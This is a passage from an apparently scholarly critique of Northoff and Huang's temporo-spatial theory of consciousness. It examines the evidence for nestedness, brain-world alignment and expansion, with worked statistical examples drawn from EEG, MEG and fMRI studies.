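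Changes in brain activity under anaesthesia may also reflect the drugs' chemical effects rather than the loss of consciousness. *Comprehensive profiling of anaesthetised brain dynamics across phylogeny* (2025) compared a large set of features of local brain activity across species and found that different anaesthetics raise and lower largely the same features, even in nematode worms. These features could be an ancient signature of consciousness, but it seems at least as likely that anaesthetics act on neurons in similar ways across species, whether or not the animal is conscious.

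### Huang's revision

In his 2023 revision of nestedness, Huang tries to match each dimension of consciousness, including awareness and arousal, to a separate feature of the brain's layout. He uses cortical gradients, which order regions by how similar their connections are. One gradient runs from sensory regions to regions that handle abstract content. It broke down in deep propofol sedation but much less under ketamine, which is consistent with people still having dreamlike experiences under ketamine. Another gradient runs from regions that become less active during tasks to regions that become more active. It broke down when people given propofol could no longer be roused even by painful pressure between the eyebrows. A third gradient, between visual and bodily regions, broke down mainly under ketamine, which Huang links to the drug's disruption of the senses.

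For nestedness in time, Huang draws on a 2020 study of what he calls the temporal circuit. The researchers used a clustering algorithm to sort moment-to-moment fMRI activity into eight recurring patterns, which formed four pairs of near opposites. In one pair, the default-mode network, which Huang associates with attention to oneself, alternates with the dorsal attention network, which he associates with attention to the surroundings. The brain moved between the patterns along regular routes in conscious people, but it reached these two networks less often in people who were unconscious, whatever the cause.

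Huang proposes that this circuit is nested within the gradients. How often each pattern occurs varies with the distances between networks in the space the gradients define, and both change with the state of consciousness. The proposal has a clear advantage over the 2017 account, because the same disturbance appears across different causes of unconsciousness, whereas timescales lengthen with some causes and shorten with others.

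The revision, however, changes what nestedness means. In 2017 it meant that slow activity contains fast activity, which researchers could check by relating the phase of one frequency to the strength of another. Now it means that the layout of the cortex constrains the order in which networks become active. Both the layout and the order come from fMRI, which cannot detect fast electrical rhythms, so they cannot show whether slow fluctuations contain those rhythms. Huang leaves connecting the layout and the order across several timescales to future research.

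## Alignment of the brain to body and world

Northoff and Huang use nestedness to explain whether someone has experience at all, and alignment to explain how a particular sound or touch enters experience and stands out against a background. Alignment is the adjustment of the brain's ongoing activity to the timing of events in the body and the world. These events range from a faint touch to a film to a lifelong rhythm such as the heartbeat. The evidence is strongest for the faint touch, but the claim about the form of consciousness depends mostly on the lifelong rhythms.

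### A single faint stimulus

Northoff and Huang distinguish two ways in which a stimulus and ongoing brain activity can match. In "phase preference", a stimulus arrives by chance when a fluctuation is at a favourable point in its cycle, so the brain has not adjusted to it. In phase shifting, the brain does adjust, by moving the favourable point to the time when it expects the next stimulus.

Simo Monto and colleagues (2008) provided the main evidence for phase preference. They gave people faint touches on the right index finger and asked them to report the ones they felt. The touches came at random intervals of 1.5 to 4.5 seconds, which kept the brain from preparing for the next one. The researchers recorded EEG with equipment that can follow very slow changes in voltage, and determined the phase of the infraslow fluctuations at each touch. People were most likely to feel a touch while the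 fluctuation was rising and least likely while it was falling. Rhythms between 1 and 40 Hz were also strongest during the rise, so the researchers found both nesting and a perceptual effect in the same recordings.

Monto's doctoral thesis, *Dynamic correlations in ongoing neuronal oscillations in humans*, puts the infraslow fluctuations at 0.01 to 0.1 Hz. Northoff and Huang give the range as 0.01 to 1 Hz, which would wrongly include cycles as short as one second. *Infraslow activity as a potential modulator of corticomotor excitability* (2019) points out that detection depended on the phase of the fluctuations but not on their amplitude.

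At 0.01 to 0.1 Hz, the rising half of a cycle lasts between 5 and 50 seconds. The touches came about every 3 seconds, so a single rise could include as few as one or two touches or as many as about 17. Hits should therefore come in runs. But anything else that changes slowly, such as drowsiness, would also produce runs. *The enigma of infra-slow fluctuations in the human EEG*, a review, describes recordings in which the phase of infraslow EEG was related to the strength of the skin conductance signal, a common measure of arousal. Perhaps Monto's participants were a little more alert during the rises. That would still be an effect of the brain's prior state on perception, but would have little to do with matching the timing of a touch.

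Northoff and Huang also cite an fMRI experiment by Huang and colleagues, unpublished at the time, in which people were briefly shown faces followed by a mask. Activity in the medial prefrontal cortex 10 to 20 seconds before a face appeared predicted whether they would see it. That is far earlier than the last second or so that researchers usually examine. Slow changes in alertness could explain the result equally well.

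### Faint sounds in the scanner

Sadaghiani, Hesselmann and Kleinschmidt (2009), in *Distributed and Antagonistic Contributions of Ongoing Activity Fluctuations to Auditory Stimulus Detection*, tested hearing with fMRI. Eleven blindfolded people listened for half-second bursts of noise over the sound of the scanner and pressed a key when they heard one. The bursts came 20 to 40 seconds apart, at a volume set to each person's threshold, and people heard 62 per cent of them. The signal in the auditory cortex was slightly higher just before bursts that people heard than just before those they missed, an effect the researchers called rather weak (p = 0.025 on a one-tailed test, which they justified by their earlier results in vision).

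Sadaghiani and colleagues found clearer effects in networks outside the auditory cortex. Hits followed higher activity in the default-mode network and in a network linked to alertness (the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and the thalamus), while misses followed higher activity in the dorsal attention network. Earlier experiments with touch and vision had suggested that default-mode activity makes perception worse. Sadaghiani and colleagues think their result differed because their listeners had to remember what the target sounded like but did not have to attend to a place. They conclude that what people are doing affects both where in the brain earlier activity matters and whether it helps or hinders perception.

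This complicates the idea that a stimulus becomes conscious by arriving at a good moment in the brain's activity, because whether a moment is good may depend on the network and the task.

Chance timing matters much less when a stimulus is strong. The same listeners heard 93 per cent of the occasional bursts that were clearly above threshold. Northoff and Huang allow for this, since they hold that an intense or long stimulus can shift the phase of ongoing activity. *The Temporally-Integrated Causality Landscape*, which sets out a different theory of consciousness, accordingly describes alignment as depending on both the timing and the strength of the stimulus. Most of what people see and hear in a day is well above threshold, so phase preference probably determines whether a stimulus is perceived in only a small share of cases.

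### Is the trough or the peak favourable?

Northoff and Huang attribute phase preference to the brain's excitability. They write that the brain is less excitable at the peak of a fluctuation, and that a stimulus arriving in the trough can produce a larger response. But their figure illustrating this account, adapted from the experiment with faint sounds, shows people hearing the sound at the peak of pre-stimulus activity and missing it in the trough.

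Other results don't settle the matter. Monto and colleagues found that detection was best during the rising phase, between the trough and the peak. Mathewson, Gratton and colleagues (2009), in *To See or Not to See*, studied the much faster alpha rhythm over the back of the head and found that people were less likely to see a masked target that coincided with a trough. Northoff and Huang cite this paper in support of phase preference, but its result contradicts their rule about troughs.

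Part of the conflict comes from comparing different signals. An EEG voltage is a difference between two electrodes, and its sign depends on which way the active neurons face and where the reference electrode sits. A trough at one electrode can be a peak at another, so a trough doesn't consistently indicate either high or low excitability. fMRI measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag neural activity. If the lag is about five seconds, it is half a cycle at 0.1 Hz, and a trough in the fMRI signal coincides with a peak in neural activity. At 0.01 Hz the same lag is only a twentieth of a cycle, so the two stay nearly in phase.

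The different signals do not explain everything, though, because the evidence for the excitable trough in infraslow activity also comes from fMRI. Huang and colleagues (2015), whom Northoff and Huang cite for it, related the phase of infraslow activity to the size of the response that followed, whereas Sadaghiani and colleagues related the level of the signal to whether people heard anything. A signal that starts low has more room to rise, and a slow fluctuation in its trough is about to rise anyway, so researchers have to subtract that spontaneous rise before attributing the rest to the stimulus. Even a truly larger response does not necessarily mean that the person is more likely to hear the sound. The level of a signal also does not determine its phase, since a high signal may be at its peak or on its way up or down.

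So the general rule that troughs are favourable should be dropped. The remaining claim is that some phase is favourable for a given signal and task, and that experimenters find out which one by experiment. In his 2023 account, Huang refers only to "preferred phases". That is safer but predicts less, because the theory doesn't identify the preferred phase in advance.

### Seeing more or saying yes more often

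There is a further problem with detection experiments. If people report more stimuli at one phase, they may be perceiving better, or they may just be readier to say yes. Researchers separate the two by including trials without a stimulus and counting false alarms. Sensitivity is

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a proportion into a distance from the middle of a normal distribution, in standard deviations. Suppose that hits rise from 50 to 60 per cent between a bad phase and a good one. If false alarms stay at 10 per cent, d′ rises from about 1.28 to 1.53. If false alarms rise to 15 per cent, d′ barely moves, and the person has only become more willing to report a stimulus.

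*Alpha-band phase modulates perceptual sensitivity by changing internal noise and sensory tuning* notes that almost all earlier studies of phase had analysed only hit rates. The researchers showed people patches of visual noise for 8 milliseconds. Half of the patches contained a faint striped pattern and half did not, so the researchers could also count false alarms at each phase. They found that sensitivity itself changes with alpha phase, which strengthens the case for phase preference in vision. However, alpha cycles last about a tenth of a second, and the finding neither supports nor weakens the infraslow results.

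### Rhythms and longer sequences

When stimuli are regular, the brain can shift the phase of its ongoing oscillations in advance. This is hard to demonstrate with a series of beeps, because each beep evokes a response, and a regular series of responses looks much like an ongoing oscillation that has aligned with the beeps. *Frequency modulation entrains slow neural oscillations and optimizes human listening behavior* avoided the problem by using a continuous sound whose frequency rose and fell regularly, without separate onsets. Slow oscillations in the brain followed the modulation, and listeners' ability to detect short silent gaps in the sound depended on the phase of the oscillation at which the gaps fell. In this case, ongoing activity adjusted to the timing of an external stimulus, and the adjustment affected perception.

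For melodies, stories and films, which are longer and less regular, Northoff and Huang rely on temporal receptive windows, the spans of time over which different brain regions can combine information. Uri Hasson and colleagues (2008) measured these windows by showing people silent films, both intact and with their segments shuffled. Early visual regions responded to a segment in much the same way wherever it appeared. Regions further from the senses responded consistently only when longer stretches of the film were intact.

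Northoff and Huang connect these windows with the long cycles of infraslow activity. They propose that stimuli arriving within one long period of high excitability are integrated, and that this gives consciousness its "cognitive unity", the way different contents belong to one experience. In their account, this integration happens mainly in the default-mode network and other midline regions, while the short windows of sensory cortex handle single, brief stimuli. They insist that stimuli are integrated only because they are close in time, regardless of their content.

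The film experiments suggest the opposite. Shuffled segments follow one another just as closely as the original ones did, so if closeness in time were enough, regions with long windows would integrate them equally well. These regions respond differently because shuffling destroys the connections in content between events. The cycle lengths are also a problem. At 0.01 Hz, about 50 seconds of high excitability would alternate with 50 seconds of low excitability, yet someone watching a film doesn't notice their experience becoming unified and then fragmenting every minute or so. A defender could appeal to many overlapping cycles in different regions, but then the unity would have to come from whatever coordinates them.

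In *From Brain Dynamics to Cognition*, a thesis from Northoff's group, Wolman (2024) found that the temporal structure of stimuli changed the brain's power spectrum at corresponding frequencies. These changes in turn affected how well people held items in working memory and how they performed in a task that required them to respond to some stimuli and not others. One of the thesis's papers extends the idea to breathing, which also couples to the timing of the environment. The thesis provides good evidence that input timing shapes brain activity and performance, but Wolman did not examine whether it shapes experience.

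*The Constrained Disorder Principle May Account for Consciousness* describes a study in which anaesthetised brains lost their scale-free dynamics and no longer followed the temporal structure of a task. This links alignment to consciousness, but not in the way the theory requires. Anaesthesia removes experience altogether, including its form, so the result can't distinguish a mechanism for the form of consciousness from one for its level.

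### The heart and the stomach

If alignment provides a constant background to experience, the heart and the stomach are obvious places to look for it, because their rhythms never stop.

Hyeong-Dong Park and colleagues (2014) used MEG to record the brain's response to each heartbeat while people tried to detect a faint visual pattern. This heartbeat-evoked response was larger before people detected the pattern than before they missed it, mainly in medial prefrontal regions. Neither changes in the body nor changes in the overall excitability of the cortex explained this difference. This is an advantage over Monto's study, where arousal remains a plausible explanation. Park and Catherine Tallon-Baudry, who also worked on the study, suggest that the brain's constant registering of the body provides a "neural subjective frame", a point of view from which someone sees.

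Northoff and Huang treat the result as a temporal match between heart and brain. But Park and colleagues found a difference in the size of the response, which could be larger without ongoing activity having shifted its timing towards the heartbeat. The finding is more direct evidence for a role of bodily signals in seeing than for alignment.

Craig Richter and colleagues (2017) did measure timing, by recording the stomach's electrical rhythm together with MEG while people rested with their eyes open. The stomach generates this rhythm itself, at about 0.05 Hz, or one cycle every 20 seconds. The strength of alpha activity in the insula and at the back of the brain varied with the phase of the stomach rhythm, which accounted for 8 per cent of the variation. The influence appeared to run from the stomach to the brain. This is cross-frequency coupling again, except that the slow rhythm comes from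 outside the brain. The participants weren't asked to detect or describe anything, so the study doesn't show whether or how the coupling affects experience.

Julia Lechinger and colleagues (2015) followed the coupling of heart and brain into sleep. Researchers usually measure such phase locking by taking the phase φ of a brain rhythm at each of N heartbeats:

L = |(1/N) Σ e^(iφ_n)|

L is the measure of phase-amplitude coupling from the previous section with every arrow set to length one. It is 1 if the rhythm is always at the same phase when the heart beats, and close to zero for a long recording if the phase is random. In waking people, Lechinger and colleagues found that activity between 2 and 6 Hz was locked to the heartbeat. The locking weakened in the three stages of non-REM sleep, but in REM sleep it was similar to that in wakefulness.

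Northoff and Huang take this pattern as a sign that alignment to the heart is related to consciousness, since people dream vividly in REM sleep. The pattern is encouraging, but the large slow waves in the EEG of deep sleep could disrupt locking at nearby frequencies whether or not the sleeper is experiencing anything. The heart also produces its own electrical signal, which reaches the scalp in time with each beat and can look like locking. Similar caution applies to the fMRI studies that relate changes in heart rate to changes in connectivity, because the heart affects blood flow, which directly affects the fMRI signal.

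### Following rhythms in schizophrenia

If healthy brains follow the rhythms of the outside world, a brain that follows them poorly might produce a different kind of experience. Northoff and Huang look for an example in schizophrenia. Peter Lakatos and colleagues (2013) recorded EEG while people attended to rhythmic stimuli. Healthy people's brain activity aligned with the stimuli, and aligned more when the task demanded effort. Patients with schizophrenia showed less alignment, and this reduction was associated with poorer performance and worse clinical symptoms.

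Northoff and Huang say the patients no longer shift their phase to outside stimuli at all, whereas Lakatos and colleagues reported only a reduction. They also cite a suggestion from the same study that the patients' brains might align with signals from inside the body instead. That would be important if true, because it would mean that their brains could still align. Testing it would require measuring alignment to the heart or stomach and to outside rhythms in the same patients.

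Following a rhythm can take effort, so patients may do it less well simply because they find it hard to concentrate. Medication could have a similar effect. The correlation with symptoms doesn't rule out either explanation, because people with worse symptoms may also concentrate less and take more medication.

Reports from people with schizophrenia do bear on the form of their experience. *From Computation to the First-Person* (Humpston, Adams and colleagues, 2019), a review by hallucination researchers, describes voices that lie between a thought and a perception. It also discusses how some patients tend to focus on tacit mental activity that normally stays in the background. They observe a thought that they would ordinarily just think, and it may come to seem foreign. This is very close to a disturbance of foreground and background in Northoff's sense.

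Humpston and colleagues mention the proposal that disrupted alignment underlies such changes. They note that the temporo-spatial theory does not explicitly address how consciousness relates to the self, although the midline regions it uses to explain alignment also matter for self-experience. They regard this as tentative evidence that thought and perception share a common basis. The evidence would be stronger if the patients with the weakest rhythm following also reported the most confusion between foreground and background.

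### From alignment to the form of consciousness

In the theory, these findings help explain the form of consciousness. The proposal is that, over long periods, the brain's activity comes to reflect the statistical regularities of the body and the environment. People are not usually conscious of these regularities as such, but the regularities shape the activity against which a particular content becomes conscious, so the content appears as part of a wider world. Northoff and Huang call the resulting tie between the brain and its surroundings the world-brain relation.

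*As without so within* (2023) replaces this broad picture with three layers of alignment, each matched to a layer of experience.

| Layer | Timescales in the brain | How the brain aligns | Layer of experience |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | Longer and more powerful | Activity has a similar layout and dynamics in different people's brains | A context that people share |
| Intermediate | A mixture of medium lengths | Intrinsic neural timescales and temporal receptive windows match the statistics of the input | Relations between different contents |
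| Foreground | Shorter and less powerful | Phases shift or reset to the onset of stimuli | Specific contents that change quickly |

The scheme clearly states the role of each kind of alignment. It also fits everyday experience. When someone follows a conversation in a café, the words change several times a second while the room stays the same, so it is natural to look for the words in fast brain activity and the room in slow activity.

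The experiment with faint touches fits the scheme less well. A touch on the finger is a brief, specific content and belongs in the foreground layer, yet infraslow activity, the slowest in the study, predicted whether people felt it. The background layer may plausibly help determine what enters the foreground. If so, slow activity is doing something other than supplying a background, and the pairing of slow with background and fast with foreground no longer holds.

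A more serious difficulty is that "background" has two meanings here. The café's tables and voices are in the background of the customer's experience because the customer is dimly conscious of them and could attend to them at any moment. Hardly anyone experiences the stomach's 20-second rhythm, which is background only in the sense that it influences brain activity while the person is conscious of something else. Northoff and Huang use evidence for the second kind of background to explain the first. They would need to show how an unnoticed rhythm contributes to the setting a person experiences.

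Attention is a rival explanation. People can usually shift their focus from the sentence on the page to the voices in the café without any change in the long-run statistics of their surroundings. On this view, attention sorts contents into foreground and background, and the brain follows a rhythm more closely because the person is attending to it. Lakatos and colleagues found that this tracking depends on effort, which fits the attention explanation well. Northoff could answer that attention only moves contents within a structure that must already exist. That may be right, but it needs evidence about the structure itself.

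### What the experiments measured

None of the alignment studies described here measured the foreground and background of experience. The table lists what participants did in each of the main studies.

| Study | What the researchers related to the brain's activity | What participants did |
|---|---|---|
| Monto and colleagues | Timing of a faint touch | Reported whether they felt it |
| Sadaghiani and colleagues | Hearing or missing a faint sound | Pressed a key when they heard it |
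| Mathewson and colleagues | Timing of a masked visual target | Reported whether they saw it |
| Park and colleagues | Heartbeats before a faint pattern | Reported whether they saw it |
| Richter and colleagues | Phase of the stomach rhythm | Rested |
| Lechinger and colleagues | Heartbeats | Stayed awake or slept |
| Lakatos and colleagues | Timing of rhythmic stimuli | Performed a task with the stimuli |

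Detection is a reasonable measure of whether a content became conscious, so it can be used to test Northoff and Huang's claim that short-term alignment helps select contents. It is not suitable for testing their claim that long-term alignment gives consciousness its form, because detecting a touch does not show how the person experienced it in relation to everything else. Two people could detect the same touches while one felt them as part of a rich scene and the other felt almost nothing else.

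An experiment on form would have to hold the content constant and ask participants what else they were aware of. For example, participants could look at a clearly visible picture while a quiet hum played, and the experimenter could interrupt them at unpredictable moments to ask whether they had been aware of the hum, the room or their own posture. If alignment produces form, their answers should vary with the coupling of brain activity to the body and the room, even when everyone saw the picture equally well. Pre-stimulus power and variability would have to be treated separately, since they may affect how vivid the picture is.

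### Dreams

Someone who dreams of running for a train experiences the train in the foreground and the station in the background. The dream has form in Northoff's sense, but the dreamer is lying in a dark bedroom where nothing has the timing or layout of a station. The organisation of experience into foreground and background therefore can't depend on the brain's current alignment with the surroundings the person experiences.

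Sleepers keep some contact with the world, and sounds can alter the timescales of their brain activity, but this contact is too weak to support the claim. The sound of a passing car may enter a dream, but it doesn't explain the platform, the crowd and the sense of being late.

Alignment with the body is a better candidate for what gives dreams their form. Lechinger and colleagues found that the brain's locking to the heartbeat in REM sleep resembled that of wakefulness. Perhaps bodily alignment is enough for experience to have a form, and alignment with the outside world determines only whether that form matches the person's surroundings. But people also report dreams after some awakenings from non-REM sleep, when locking to the heartbeat is weaker on average. Researchers could wake sleepers repeatedly from the same stage of non-REM sleep and compare heartbeat locking before awakenings with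 and without a dream. If the locking did not differ, or if dreams with weak locking had as clear a foreground and background as dreams with strong locking, bodily alignment would not be what gives dreams their form.

Northoff and Huang can also point out that they meant alignment over a lifetime. On this reading, years of contact with the world shape the brain's spontaneous activity, and the dreaming brain draws on that structure. This is the most convincing way to accommodate dreams, but it brings the theory close to what nearly everyone accepts, that people dream of stations because they have learned what stations are like. The theory's distinctive claim would then be that what the brain has learned takes the form of timescales and phases in its spontaneous activity, and that this structure organises the dream. Studies of how waking brains respond to heartbeats and faint sounds don't test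 this claim.

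## Expansion and the contents of experience

In the theory, alignment prepares the brain for a sound or a pattern and supplies its background. Expansion is the step at which the sound or pattern becomes an experience, so Northoff and Huang's account of what people experience depends mostly on expansion. But the term "expansion" has had two meanings, and evidence for one does not necessarily support the other.

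### Two meanings of expansion

In 2017 Northoff and Huang used "expansion" to mean that a stimulus affects the brain for longer, and over a wider area, than its own duration and size would suggest. They connected this with the way listeners seem to go on hearing the last notes of a melody after the sound has stopped. They suggested that the extra duration and extent come from the brain's spontaneous activity, which covers a much wider range of timescales than any single stimulus. They also thought that a stimulus expands most when it suppresses the brain's ongoing fluctuations well.

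By 2022 "expansion" also applied to pre-stimulus activity, which Northoff and Zilio describe as expanding into the response and shaping the experience. They call what this activity carries into the response "pre-phenomenal", meaning that it limits which contents can come next but is not itself an experience.

Their example of the bang, which people hear as a starting gun in a stadium and as a hunter's shot in a forest, shows how the two meanings differ. In the 2017 sense, the bang could expand equally in two listeners' brains, with responses of the same length and reach, and expansion would then not explain why the listeners hear different things. In the 2022 sense, expansion could explain the difference, because each brain carries something different into its response.

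However, the example fits the pre-stimulus period less well than it seems. A spectator who spends the last second before the race looking at a phone will still hear the sound as a starting gun, because they know where they are. That knowledge lasts for hours, and the brain may store it in the connections between neurons rather than in its momentary activity.

Better evidence comes from fMRI studies that Northoff and Zilio cite, in which people looked at a drawing that can look like either a vase or a face. They tended to see a face if their fusiform face area had been more active just before the drawing appeared, and a vase if it had been less active. The drawing was the same each time, so the brain's momentary state is a much more likely explanation for the difference than general knowledge of the setting.

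### Long responses to a faint pattern

The main evidence for expansion in the 2017 sense is an MEG experiment. Li, Hill and He (2014), in *Spatiotemporal Dissociation of Brain Activity underlying Subjective Awareness, Objective Performance and Confidence*, showed 11 people a faint striped patch for 33 to 67 milliseconds, choosing a duration at which each person saw it about half the time. After the screen had stayed blank for three to six seconds, participants reported which way the stripes tilted, whether they had seen the patch, and how confident they were that they had or had not seen it.

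These answers let the researchers separate seeing the patch from judging it correctly and from feeling confident. Participants got the tilt right on 96.8 per cent of trials when they saw the patch and on 62 per cent when they said they had not, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. So there were plenty of trials with a correct answer and no reported experience.

On seen trials, a slow shift in the magnetic field began about 300 milliseconds after the patch and lasted two to three seconds, at least 30 times as long as the patch. No such shift occurred on unseen trials, even when participants identified the tilt correctly. The link between slow activity and seeing remained after the researchers controlled for accuracy and confidence, both of which were associated with briefer activity. The activity related to seeing appeared at the back of the brain at about 200 milliseconds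 and had spread to temporal, parietal and frontal areas by about 300 milliseconds.

This fits the 2017 idea of expansion very well. But participants also had to remember for several seconds whether they had seen the patch. On seen trials they had a clear tilt to remember too, so some of the long response could reflect memory. Li and colleagues tested a second group with a wait of only 200 milliseconds. This group did no better, so the participants in the main experiment had probably not forgotten much, but that control does not show what their brains were doing during the longer wait.

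The timing is also awkward for the theory. It places expansion in the early part of the response and assigns later frontal and parietal activity to globalisation, but the long response starts at about 300 milliseconds and includes frontal and parietal areas. Most of this evidence for expansion therefore comes from the period the theory assigns to globalisation.

### Responses to magnetic pulses

Northoff and Huang also rely on experiments with transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head produces a brief magnetic pulse that activates the cortex underneath. EEG then records how the activity spreads. Adenauer Casali and colleagues (2013) used this method on people in conscious and unconscious states. According to Northoff and Huang's summary, pulses over premotor and parietal cortex set off long, widespread activity in conscious people, but much shorter and more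 confined activity in sleep, under anaesthesia and in unresponsive wakefulness syndrome.

This result probably concerns the level of consciousness more than its contents. The researchers compared conscious with unconscious people, whereas a test of content would compare conscious people who do and do not experience a particular thing. The long response is to a pulse over premotor cortex, not to something the person sees. The paper's title also describes the measure as an index of consciousness "independent of sensory processing".

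Northoff and Huang cite the result as evidence both that nestedness underlies the level of consciousness and that expansion underlies phenomenal features. They link the two by proposing that a less nested brain produces a more limited response to the pulse, and they suggest testing this by recording spontaneous activity in the same people. If they are right, a brain needs a certain level of consciousness before anything can expand in it. It would still be unclear whether expansion determines which of several possible contents a conscious person experiences.

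The team's measure, the perturbational complexity index, also reflects more than the response's duration and extent. It depends on how much a computer can compress a record of the response. A response is easy to compress if it stays in one place or takes the same form all over the cortex, so only responses that are both widespread and varied score highly.

Generalised epileptic seizures involve strong, lasting activity across much of the cortex, yet the person is usually unconscious. This counts against Northoff and Zilio's claim that a content is more likely to become conscious the longer and further it expands. They could answer that a seizure destroys the nestedness that expansion depends on. That is reasonable, but it means that duration and reach alone are not enough to make a content conscious.

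Magnetic pulses could also provide evidence about the contents of experience. A pulse over visual cortex can make people see a brief flash. Researchers could set the pulse at a strength that produces a flash about half the time, then compare the brain's responses on trials with and without a flash. The person would be equally awake in both cases, so a longer or wider response on the flash trials would be much better evidence for expansion.

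### Additive and non-additive interaction

In its 2022 sense, expansion depends on how the response to a stimulus combines with the activity already under way. Suppose that activity in a region is at either 40 or 60 units before a stimulus, that the stimulus always adds 50, and that the person sees the stimulus if the total exceeds 100. They will see it when activity starts at 60 and miss it when activity starts at 40. This interaction is additive because the stimulus adds the same amount both times, even though the starting level determines whether the person sees it. It would be non-additive if the stimulus added 50 to a starting level of 60 but only 30 to a starting level of 40.

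Pre-stimulus activity can therefore predict perception without any non-additive interaction, yet Northoff and Zilio treat such predictions as support for that interaction. The result with the vase and the face, for example, could arise if ongoing activity in the face area simply added to the response to the picture, making the face more likely to be seen.

To find out whether an interaction is additive, researchers have to measure how the effect of the stimulus changes with the starting level. Wainio-Theberge, Wolff and Northoff (2021), in *Dynamic relationships between spontaneous and evoked electrophysiological activity*, did this for each frequency band, with a method that Huang and colleagues had developed for fMRI:

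1. They measured the power in the last 100 milliseconds before each stimulus and split the trials at the median into a high group and a low group.
2. They followed the power in each group for 800 milliseconds after the stimulus.
3. They did the same for "pseudotrials", which are stretches of the recording between stimuli, and split these by their own starting levels.
4. They subtracted the pseudotrials from the real trials, high from high and low from low.
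5. They compared what remained in the two groups.

The pseudotrials correct for regression to the mean. If researchers select moments of unusually high power, power will usually fall afterwards whatever else happens.

Suppose that power averages 100 units overall, 120 in the high group and 80 in the low group. Suppose also that without a stimulus, half of the difference from the average disappears within 300 milliseconds, so the high group drifts down to 110 and the low group up to 90. A stimulus that always lowers power by 20 would then leave the groups at 90 and 70. Power has fallen by 30 in the high group and by only 10 in the low group, which looks like a strong non-additive interaction. Once the researchers subtract the drift, they recover the true effect of −20 in both groups. The table compares this case with one in which the stimulus does lower power more when power is high.

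| Effect of the stimulus | Group | Before | After | Change | Change in pseudotrials | Corrected effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Additive | High | 120 | 90 | −30 | −10 | −20 |
| Additive | Low | 80 | 70 | −10 | +10 | −20 |
| Non-additive | High | 120 | 84 | −36 | −10 | −26 |
| Non-additive | Low | 80 | 76 | −4 | +10 | −14 |

### Opposite effects in the delta and alpha bands

Wainio-Theberge and colleagues applied the method to MEG recordings from 474 people, who pressed a button whenever a checkerboard and a tone appeared together. In the alpha band, the stimulus reduced power more when power had been high beforehand. The difference between trials with high and low prior power peaked at 17 per cent, between 300 and 400 milliseconds after the stimulus. In the delta band, the stimulus increased power more when power had been high beforehand, with a difference of up to 33 per cent between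 150 and 250 milliseconds. Both effects also appeared in a smaller EEG dataset of people making moral decisions, although theta-band results differed between the two datasets.

The effect of a stimulus therefore depends on the prior state, and the direction of this dependence varies with frequency. The alpha result is more secure than the delta result. A delta cycle lasts between 250 milliseconds and a second, so an estimate of delta power in a 100-millisecond window also draws on neighbouring activity, including part of the response. The researchers warn that this may exaggerate the delta effect, although the effect remained significant when they allowed for this.

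Oscillations contributed more to these effects than scale-free activity in the same frequency bands. This counts slightly against Northoff and Huang's 2017 suggestion that expansion might show up in how a stimulus changes scale-free activity. But the power-law exponent did depend on its own level before the stimulus, so their suggestion may still be partly right.

The alpha result raises a more serious difficulty. Northoff and Zilio argue that a stimulus is more likely to become conscious if it can change ongoing activity a lot. Alpha activity changes most when its power is high beforehand, yet work on faint visual stimuli links greater awareness to low alpha power. The non-additive case in the table suggests a possible solution. Power falls further in the high group but still ends at a higher level, 84 rather than 76. Perhaps seeing depends on how low alpha power gets rather than how far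 it falls, in which case the size of the interaction would not matter for seeing.

Li and colleagues did find a larger drop in alpha power on seen trials. This may not support Northoff and Zilio, because the drop came between about half a second and a second after the patch, late enough to be a consequence of having seen it. Wainio-Theberge and colleagues used a checkerboard and a tone that were easy to perceive and did not compare conscious with unconscious perception, so their results can't settle the question.

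### Trial-to-trial variability

Trial-to-trial variability is how much the response to the same stimulus differs between presentations. Researchers usually calculate it as the standard deviation across trials at each moment. It typically decreases about 100 to 500 milliseconds after a stimulus, and Northoff and Zilio take this decrease as a sign of non-additive interaction.

They reason that, because the stimulus never changes, the differences between trials can come only from earlier activity. This is too strong. The brain's activity also fluctuates after a stimulus arrives, and the participant's attention may wander. A better argument uses the formula for the variance of a sum:

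σ²(X + Y) = σ²(X) + σ²(Y) + 2rσ(X)σ(Y)

X is the ongoing activity, Y is the change that the stimulus produces, and r is the correlation between them. Suppose X has a standard deviation of 20 and Y has one of 10. If r is 0, the standard deviation of activity rises to about 22.4 after the stimulus. If r is −0.6, it falls to about 16.1. It can fall only if r is negative, which means that the stimulus adds less, or takes away more, when ongoing activity is high. But a negative r does not always produce a fall. If r is −0.2, the standard deviation rises slightly to 20.5, even though the stimulus's effect still depends on ongoing activity.

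The formula supports this inference only if the ongoing fluctuations stay the same size after the stimulus, and often they do not. A stimulus tends to weaken alpha oscillations, and weaker oscillations differ less between trials even without a non-additive interaction. When Wainio-Theberge and colleagues simulated this situation with no interaction, variability still fell. In their MEG data on field strength rather than power, variability also fell, but the pseudotrial method gave a positive correlation instead of the negative one that the fall should indicate. So a fall in variability is fairly weak evidence for a non-additive interaction unless researchers check it against pseudotrials.

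Baria, Maniscalco and He (2017), in *Initial-state-dependent, robust, transient neural dynamics encode conscious visual perception*, compared variability on seen and unseen trials. They appear to have reanalysed Li and colleagues' recordings, because the number of participants and the behavioural results are identical, so the two papers are not independent evidence. They described the slow activity at each moment as a point in a five-dimensional space and measured the size of the region filled by the points from different trials. On trials with a correct answer, this region shrank after the patch by 47.7 per cent when the patch was seen and by 18 per cent when it was unseen.

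These figures make the effect look larger than it is. The size of the region is the product of the spread in all five dimensions, so a reduction of 47.7 per cent corresponds to about 12 per cent in each dimension, and a reduction of 18 per cent to about 4 per cent. The difference between seen and unseen trials was still statistically significant.

Aaron Schurger and colleagues (2015) similarly reported that cortical activity is more stable when people consciously perceive a stimulus. "Stable" could mean that activity changes little from moment to moment, or that it takes a similar course on every trial. Slow activity in Baria and colleagues' data was stable only in the second sense. It changed faster on seen trials than on unseen ones, with a peak at about 400 milliseconds, but its course varied less between trials. Activity between 5 and 30 Hz changed more slowly on seen trials, so it was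 also stable from moment to moment.

Low variability on seen trials is a problem for the 2022 meaning of expansion. If variability after a stimulus indicates how much earlier activity has carried over, as Northoff and Zilio hold, then less carries over when people see the stimulus than when they miss it. Baria and colleagues conclude that activity on seen trials is robust to small differences in the starting state. This fits the 2017 account, in which the stimulus suppresses ongoing fluctuations, much better than it fits the carry-over account. Northoff and Zilio could reply that the brain carries over the timescales and spatial layout of its earlier activity rather than its momentary level. That may be true, but trial-to-trial variability would then be the wrong measure of carry-over.

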